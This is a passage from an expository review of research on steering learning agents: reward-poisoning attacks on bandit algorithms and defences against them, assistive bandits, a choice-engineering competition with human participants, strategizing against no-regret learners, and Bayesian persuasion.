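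For two arms with means of 0.6 and 0.5 and a budget of 10, the extra allowance for each arm is $10/n$ after $n$ plays of that arm. The two allowances together fall to the gap of 0.1 only after 200 plays of each arm. Those 200 plays of the worse arm add 20 to the regret, even if nobody tampers. In general, Wang and colleagues proved that regret is at most of order $\sum_a \ln T/\Delta_a+KC$, and that a steerer with budget $C$ can force a loss of order $KC$ on any learner. Liu and Lai use a similar allowance to enlarge the bonus in a UCB rule, so their learner still chooses the highest index. Its regret is of order $\log T$ or the budget, whichever is larger.

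An unknown budget is much harder to defend against. Wang and colleagues draw on an earlier result that if a learner has regret $R$ without tampering, a steerer can force its regret to be proportional to $T$ with tampering of about the same order as $R$. A little tampering is therefore enough to mislead an efficient learner, because such a learner collects little evidence about the arms it rejects. A learner that doesn't know the budget has to explore more than it otherwise would. Wang and colleagues' algorithm for this case has regret of order $\sqrt{KT}+KC^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, this guarantee is worthless once $C$ reaches 1,000, because $C^2$ is then as large as the number of rounds.

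If the steerer must commit to its changes before seeing which arm the learner plays, the learner can choose at random, so that some changes are wasted on arms it doesn't play. To hide the best arm, the steerer must then spoil that arm's reward in every round, which takes a total amount of tampering proportional to $T$. If the learner doesn't know the steerer's budget, its extra regret grows in proportion to the total tampering instead of its square. Randomness gives no such protection against a steerer who acts after seeing the choice.

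Thompson sampling can also be made more robust to tampered rewards. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) reports simulations with five arms, 5,000 rounds and a tampering budget of 25. The regret of ordinary algorithms rose quickly throughout, which suggests that they rarely played the best arm. The robust versions found the best arm after some early exploration and then played it most of the time.

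A learner can also check some of the rewards, for instance by auditing reviews or using a secure connection. Rangi and colleagues proved that about $\log T$ checked rewards are enough to bring regret back to order $\log T$, no matter how much the steerer tampers with the rest, and that no algorithm can do this with fewer than order $\log T$ checks. The learner can compare the arms using only checked rewards, then commit to the one that did best and ignore later reports.

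That number depends on how close the arms are, which the learner doesn't know at the start, so a fixed allowance of checks may run out. If the learner can make only $B$ checks, and the steerer must act before seeing its choice, Rangi and colleagues' algorithm limits regret to about the smaller of $C$ and $T/\sqrt B$, apart from logarithmic factors. With 10,000 checks in a million rounds, $T/\sqrt B$ is 10,000, or 0.01 per round, however large the steerer's budget. Rangi and colleagues leave open how well a fixed number of checks can protect a learner from a steerer who sees each choice before acting.

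## How steering and assistance depend on the model of the learner

A steerer who mistakes a UCB1 learner for a greedy one ignores the exploration bonuses and can get the payment badly wrong. A helper who similarly misjudges how the learner chooses may leave it doing worse than it would have done alone.

### Helping someone whose rewards you can't see

A robot that helps someone arrange her desk can see which layouts she asks for, but not how much she likes them. If she is still finding out what she likes, her early requests are a poor guide to her preferences. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, turned this into a bandit problem with two players. Each round has three steps:

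1. The person suggests an arm, based on the arms played so far and the rewards they gave.
2. The robot sees her suggestion and plays either that arm or a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the robot played and what reward it gave.

The robot's goal is to maximise the person's total reward, but it never sees a reward, so it has to infer from her suggestions which arms are good.

If the person already knows her preferences and only slips occasionally, the robot can simply play the arm she has suggested most often. Suppose two arms have means that differ by 0.1, and she suggests the better one 90% of the time. A bound from Chan and colleagues then limits the expected regret to

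$$\frac{0.1}{(\sqrt{0.9}-\sqrt{0.1})^2}=0.25$$

in total, however long the game lasts. An ordinary bandit learner can't match this, because its regret must grow at least logarithmically.

The same robot can fail with a greedy learner. The safe arm always gives 0.5, and the risky arm succeeds six times in ten. If the person suggests the risky arm first, the robot plays it, and it may fail. She then suggests the safe arm, but the arms are now tied at one suggestion each, and the robot breaks the tie in favour of the risky arm. If that play fails too, she suggests the safe arm again, and the robot plays it because it leads by two suggestions to one. The safe arm gives the 0.5 she expected, so neither average changes. She therefore keeps suggesting it, and the robot plays it in every later round.

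This sequence alone has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, and the team loses 0.1 per round from then on. The robot counts each new suggestion as more evidence that she likes the safe arm, but they are all based on the same two failures.

### Why a little exploration is enough

The robot can fix this by trying arms that the person wouldn't. Chan and colleagues proved that this works for any "noisily greedy" person, meaning one who suggests the arm with the highest average more often than any other arm. The robot explores in some rounds, which become rarer over time. For example, it could explore in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, playing each arm in turn, and play the person's most frequent suggestion in the remaining rounds.

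The person's averages include every play, whoever chose it. After enough exploratory rounds, her average for the risky arm approaches 0.6 and she starts to suggest it. Once those suggestions outnumber her earlier ones for the safe arm, the robot plays the risky arm in every round not set aside for exploration. In a million rounds, it sets aside only 1,000 and plays the worse arm in half of them, which lowers the total reward by about 50.

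An ε-greedy person playing alone keeps choosing bad arms at a steady rate, but the robot ignores these choices as long as they remain a minority. The proof shows only that the average regret per round shrinks to zero, not how fast. A person who suggested the wrong arm for the first 1,000 rounds would need to suggest the right one about 1,000 more times before the robot switched to it.

### A poor player who is easy to help

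A learner who follows "win-stay, lose-shift" repeats an arm after a reward of 1 and switches to a random other arm after a reward of 0. With two arms that succeed 60% and 50% of the time, she leaves the better arm after 40% of her plays and the worse arm after 50%. In the long run, she therefore plays the better arm only five-ninths of the time, and her regret grows by about 0.044 per round.

But with a robot's help, she can do as well as the best possible bandit player. If the robot plays arm 3 and she then suggests arm 3, the robot can infer that the arm gave a 1, and if she suggests any other arm, that it gave a 0. The robot can therefore reconstruct every reward and run any bandit algorithm, using her suggestions only as reports of the rewards. Chan and colleagues point out that she could just as well suggest one fixed arm after every success and another after every failure.

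Win-stay, lose-shift isn't a strict index policy. After each of two arms has failed once, the learner returns to the one that failed first, so her choice depends on the order of the failures as well as each arm's record. So a learner doesn't need an index to be easy to help, but her choices do have to carry information about her rewards.

Chan and colleagues also show that, for the robot to pick the best of $N$ arms that are equally likely to be best, with an error probability of at most $f$, the learner's suggestions must carry at least $(1-f)\log_2 N-1$ bits about which arm is best. With four arms and a 5% chance of error, that is 0.9 bits. In simulations of 12 learning rules, those whose first five choices carried more information about the best arm tended to have lower regret with a robot's help (correlation −0.82). Learners who chose less randomly were generally easier to help.

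### Robots trained for the wrong person

To test what happens when the robot has the wrong model of the person, Chan and colleagues trained a separate robot for each of six simulated people, then paired each robot with all six. The games had four arms and 50 rounds, and each arm's success rate was equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The table shows how much the robot changed the total reward, compared with the person playing alone.

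| Person's actual rule | Robot assumes ε-greedy | Win-stay, lose-shift | Thompson sampling | Upper credible limit | Gittins index | Already knows the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | **+2.13** | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +0.94 | **+3.75** | +0.80 | +0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.33 | +0.66 | **+0.60** | +0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
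| Upper credible limit | +1.76 | −1.19 | +2.51 | **+2.43** | +0.74 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | **−0.71** | −1.50 |

The bold figures are for robots with the correct model. "Upper credible limit" is a noisy rule similar to Bayes-UCB, which psychologists have used as a model of people. The ε-greedy learner gained 2.13 from a robot with the correct model of her and lost 3.95 with one that modeled her as already knowing the means. Every other wrong model also made her worse off.

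Some wrong models did much less damage than others. The robot trained for an ε-greedy person helped all four of the learners who had room to improve. The robot trained for a Gittins learner made everyone worse off except the person using an upper credible limit. It lowered even the Gittins learner's reward, although copying every suggestion would have left that reward unchanged. Chan and colleagues attribute this loss to their training method, which finds only approximately optimal robots. With the robot trained for win-stay, lose-shift, the player using that strategy had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided player.

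A wrong model of the learner can also mislead an observer who only watches. After five choices by an ε-greedy learner, an observer who assumed that the learner knew the true success rates estimated those rates less accurately than someone who had seen none of the choices.

In another version of the game, the robot had to choose in each round between playing an arm itself and letting the person play. Robots that expected a learner developed a strategy of trying all the arms so that she could form good estimates, then watching what she chose, and then playing that arm until the end. Robots that expected her to know the means skipped the first step. The people in these experiments were simulated, so the results show how much the model can matter but not which model suits real people.

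### A competition to steer people

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition that tests models of real people by using the models to steer people's choices. A participant chooses between two options 100 times. After each choice she learns whether it earned a reward, but not what the other option would have given. Each entrant decides in which rounds each option carries a reward, and must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option. The schedule that gets people to choose the target option most often wins.

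An option's rewards count towards its total of 25 even if nobody collects them, so an entrant can try to place the non-target option's rewards where people won't find them. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the entrants, describes a simple way to do this. People seldom switch right after a reward, so if the target gives a reward in one round, a reward on the other option in the next round will usually go uncollected.

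The competition had two tracks, which the organisers judged separately. In the static track, entrants fixed the whole schedule in advance. In the dynamic track, they wrote a program that could respond to each participant's choices.

Dan and Loewenstein first showed with a simulated participant how much the right model could help. The participant used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each option's reward and usually picks the option with the higher estimate, much like a noisy index policy. The table shows how often the participant chose the target.

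| Schedule designed for | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (the correct model) | 64% | 70% |
| CATIE (a wrong model) | 53% | 52% |
| No model: target's rewards first, the other option's last | 55% | not reported |

With the wrong model, a sophisticated schedule did slightly worse than the simple idea of making a good first impression.

With real people, a schedule built on CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration) did best. The model combines several habits that psychologists have observed. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), more than 3,000 people took part, and the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning and those based on intuition alone. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) conclude that quantitative models are ready to be used to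 shape behaviour. Plonsky helped to design CATIE, and the organisers had said that winners might be invited to co-write the paper.

Q-learning's defeat in the contest fits the earlier evidence that running averages don't capture some human habits, such as favouring an option whose rewards are rising. But the contest compared particular schedules, so an entrant could also have done poorly because it hadn't found the best schedule for the model.

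### The rival entry

Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, also report a win, with a dynamic program called RaCaS, based on the idea that people enjoy discovering a regular pattern. The program rewarded every second choice of the target at first, then every third, every fourth and finally every fifth. If the participant tried the other option, the pattern stopped until she had committed to the target again.

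Participants chose the target 69.8% of the time, more than under any other schedule in either track. They collected about 25 of the 50 rewards on average, roughly what they would have got by choosing at random. Those who chose the target 40–60% of the time averaged 28, compared with 24.6 for the rest.

Hebrew University doesn't say which track CATIE won, but it must have been the static one, because RaCaS beat every schedule in both tracks. RaCaS could react to each person, and in the simulations this alone raised the share of target choices from 64% to 70% for the same model. RaCaS's lead over a static CATIE schedule therefore doesn't show that a taste for patterns explains people's choices better than CATIE does.

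The reported advantage of models over intuition also needs qualifying. In the static track, the team behind RaCaS entered schedules based on intuition. *Behind RaCaS* reports that the best of these drew about 64% of choices to the target, which was not significantly different from the winner's share. CATIE may still have beaten the intuitive schedules as a group, but its lead over the best of them was too small to be conclusive.

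The success of RaCaS doesn't rule out an index either. The program mostly placed the other option's rewards in rounds when it predicted the participant would choose the target, so people who tried the other option often found nothing. They therefore saw a lower average reward from it than from the target and tried it less, which made its remaining rewards easier to hide. A learner with no interest in patterns could be steered the same way. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues accept that they can't yet separate the appeal of predictability from other explanations, such as a feeling of control or a dislike of ambiguity.

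### Mean-based learners

In a game, a learner's rewards depend on what another player does, so they needn't vary around a fixed mean. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a learner who faces an optimizer, a player who knows how the learner behaves and plans accordingly. A learner is "no-regret" if any shortfall between its average payoff and that of the best single action played throughout shrinks to zero over time.

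Many common no-regret algorithms are mean-based. Let $\sigma_{i,t}$ be the total that action $i$ would have earned if the learner had played it in each of the first $t$ rounds. A learner is $\gamma$-mean-based if, whenever

$$\sigma_{i,t}<\sigma_{j,t}-\gamma T$$

for some other action $j$, it plays $i$ with probability at most $\gamma$. Here $T$ is the length of the game, and $\gamma$ must shrink to zero as $T$ grows. With $T=1{,}000$ and $\gamma=0.01$, an action that is more than 10 points behind gets at most 1% of the probability.

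These totals include rounds in which the learner played something else, so an action's score can change even when the learner doesn't play it. Some mean-based learners see the reward every action would have given, like an investor following share prices. Others, including common versions of Exp3, estimate it. An index learner scores an arm using only the rounds in which it played that arm. A greedy index learner that has settled on a safe arm isn't mean-based, because it keeps playing that arm even when another would have given far more reward. The mean-based condition also allows any choice when the totals are close, whereas an index policy has to pick the arm with the highest index.

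### How to earn more than the commitment payoff

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) works through a small game from Deng and colleagues. The optimizer picks a row, the learner picks a column, and each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose the optimizer commits to playing Top with a fixed probability $p$, and the learner gives its best response. If $p$ is below one half, the learner plays Middle and the optimizer gets −2. If $p$ is between one half and about 0.91, the learner plays Right and the optimizer averages $2-4p$, which is never above zero. If $p$ is higher still, the learner plays Left and the optimizer gets 0. The most the optimizer can get by committing is therefore 0, which is called its Stackelberg payoff.

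The optimizer can do much better by changing its play halfway through. The table shows 1,000 rounds against a learner that starts with Left and always picks the action with the highest total.

| Rounds | Optimizer | Learner | Totals at the end: Left, Middle, Right | Optimizer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

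The optimizer earns 0.9 per round instead of 0. Middle would have been the learner's best reply throughout the second half, but Middle's total was so low by then that it took 500 rounds to recover. Deng and colleagues proved that the same plan works against any mean-based learner, with small losses while the learner is switching.

The learner finishes with a total of 0, and no single action played throughout would have earned more, so it has no regret in the usual sense. But it would have earned 450 more by playing Middle whenever it played Right. This gain is its swap regret, the most it could have gained by consistently replacing each of its actions with another. A no-swap-regret learner keeps this gain small relative to the length of the game.

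Such a learner has to compare each action with the alternatives over only the rounds in which it played that action. Once it switches to Right, the optimizer has played Bottom in every round in which the learner played Right, and Middle would have given the learner 1 more than Right in each of those rounds. The learner soon moves to Middle, and the optimizer gets −2.

The general proof uses the same idea. It groups the rounds by the learner's action and treats how often the optimizer played each row in a group as a mixed strategy. If the learner has almost no swap regret, its action in each group must be close to a best response to that group's mixture. The optimizer could have committed to any of these mixtures from the start, so it can't have averaged much more than its Stackelberg payoff in any group.

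An index learner that goes by its own averages does even worse here. The optimizer plays Top for three rounds while the learner tries each action once and records 0.1 for Left, −1 for Middle and 0 for Right. The optimizer then switches to Bottom. The learner plays Left once more, and its average for Left falls to −0.45. It then moves to Right and stays there, because Right always yields 0 and its average for Middle remains −1. The optimizer gets 2 in each of the last 996 rounds.

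### Limits of the protection

A no-regret learner with only two actions also has no swap regret, so the optimizer can't beat its Stackelberg payoff. The same limit applies when the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount. Deng and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, the optimizer can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg payoff against any no-regret learner. In the example, the optimizer could play Top 51% of the time. Right would then be the learner's only best response, and the optimizer would average −0.04.

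A learner can obtain the stronger guarantee by running a separate copy of a no-regret algorithm for each action and combining their recommendations. Under the guarantee in Hartline's review, a learner with $k$ actions then needs about $k$ times as many rounds to reach the same level of regret.

A learner with a little swap regret can also give the optimizer more than its Stackelberg payoff for a long time. Hartline gives an example in which the learner loses only 0.01 by choosing the action that the optimizer prefers. The optimizer's Stackelberg payoff is 0, but it can get 0.5 per round when the learner's swap regret averages 0.005 per round.

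When players have private information or the game has several stages, the learner must meet stronger conditions than no swap regret. Budgets, such as those of advertisers bidding in auctions, cause a further problem. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) notes that a learner with a budget can't guarantee low regret against every opponent. The paper's goal is instead a learner that nobody can manipulate and that still does well during any stretch in which the opponent sticks to a fixed mixture of actions.

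### When the steerer doesn't know the learner

The optimizer in the example knew the learner's payoffs and that the learner was mean-based. Even so, finding the best plan can be very hard. The optimizer can calculate its best commitment efficiently, but according to *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025), finding its best play against a learning opponent is NP-hard in general games. No efficient method works in all cases unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) gives hardness results for maximising the optimizer's reward over the whole course of play against a specified learner.

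If the optimizer doesn't know the learner's payoffs, it may not even secure its Stackelberg payoff. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar proved this in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) for an optimizer who knows only that the learner has no regret. They constructed two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the optimizer uses, some no-regret learner makes it fall short of the Stackelberg payoff by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games. A learner can make some bad choices and still have no regret in the long run, so it can use those choices to hide its payoffs.

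Steering becomes possible again when the steerer knows more about the learning rule. Liu and Ratliff's steerer could find the right payments because it knew how the learner combined them with its averages. Zhang and colleagues give two similar cases in games. In one, the learner has two actions and each update raises its payoff. In the other, it uses a standard gradient method whose settings the optimizer knows.

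In both cases, the optimizer first estimates the learner's payoffs from its responses, then commits to a mixture with a safety margin. Suppose it estimates that the learner in the small game switches from Middle to Right when Top's probability reaches 0.5, with an error of up to 0.02. The optimizer can then play Top 53% of the time, which ensures that the learner chooses Right and gives the optimizer an average payoff of −0.12. A better estimate would allow a smaller margin. The average payoff approaches the Stackelberg value as long as estimation takes a vanishing share of the game.

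*Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) considers how an optimizer might use advice about the learner's algorithm to find a good strategy efficiently.

A steerer may also have a list of possible learning rules without knowing which is correct. In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2025) study a mediator who adds rewards to guide a group of learners. In one example, two people get 5 points each if they both hunt and 2 each if they both gather. If only one hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the gatherer gets 4. Hunting therefore earns more on average only if the other person hunts more than two-thirds of the time. A 1-point bonus for hunting lowers that threshold to one-third, and once both people hunt often enough, the mediator can stop adding the bonus.

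How long the mediator must pay depends on how quickly the two people adjust. The mediator gets only one attempt with them, but it can practise beforehand on a simulation of each learning rule on its list. Huang and colleagues use this practice to find a strategy that reacts to what the people have done so far. If they respond slowly to the first bonuses, for example, the mediator can conclude that one of the slower rules is more likely and adjust the later bonuses. With a short list, the method tracks how likely each rule is, while with a long list it first explores to identify the rule and then steers. The theory assumes that the true rule is on the list.

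It also assumes that the learners are "Markovian", meaning that their next choice probabilities depend only on their current ones and the rewards. This excludes most index learners. For example, two greedy learners may both be playing arm A with certainty, one after two plays and the other after 1,000. The same bad reward may make the first switch arms but not the second, so the mediator would have to track their records as well as their choices.

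### Advising someone who plans ahead

A steerer with no money and no control over the rewards may still have useful information. A navigation app knows about traffic that a driver can't see, and may want to send her somewhere she wouldn't otherwise go. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making*, by Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, studies an adviser that tells the user its rule for giving advice and then sticks to it. The user follows the advice only when this is in her interest.

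They proved that the adviser can find the best rule efficiently if the user is myopic, which here means that she cares only about her reward in the current step. If she also cares about later rewards, even finding an approximately best rule is NP-hard. With 100 situations in which the adviser knows something she doesn't, no efficient method can guarantee much more than one-hundredth of the best possible payoff, unless P = NP.

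Advising a far-sighted user is difficult because advice in one situation changes what she wants to do in another. In an example from Gan and colleagues, a driver at a first stop can take either of two roads to a second. She gains 1 point on one road and loses 1 on the other, and only the app has information on which is which. She could also take a sure gain of 0.1 instead. From the second stop, she can return to the first and gain nothing, or continue to a third and gain 0.1. The app gets 1 point whenever she takes the good road and 10 if she reaches the third stop. For both the driver and the app, a point in each step is worth half as much as one in the step before.

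A myopic driver is easy to steer. The app tells her which road is good, and she takes it, then continues to the third stop because 0.1 is better than nothing. The app's payoff is 1 + 10/2 = 6. A far-sighted driver who gets the same advice goes back and forth between the first two stops, because the app will show her the good road every time she returns. The app gets only 1.33, losing more than three-quarters of its expected payoff by assuming she is myopic.

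The app could give her less information by recommending the good road 10% of the time and picking one of the two at random otherwise. Returning to the first stop is then no longer worth her while, and the app's payoff rises to 5.55. The app can get the full 6 by telling her the truth and threatening to stop giving advice if she ever ignores it, because she then has nothing to gain by going back.

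Gan and colleagues showed that an adviser can, in general, compute a threat of this kind efficiently. With it, the adviser earns as much as it could from a user who plans ahead but expects no further advice, although a different rule may earn more. In this example, the threat also works on a myopic driver, so the app can use it without determining which kind of driver it is advising.
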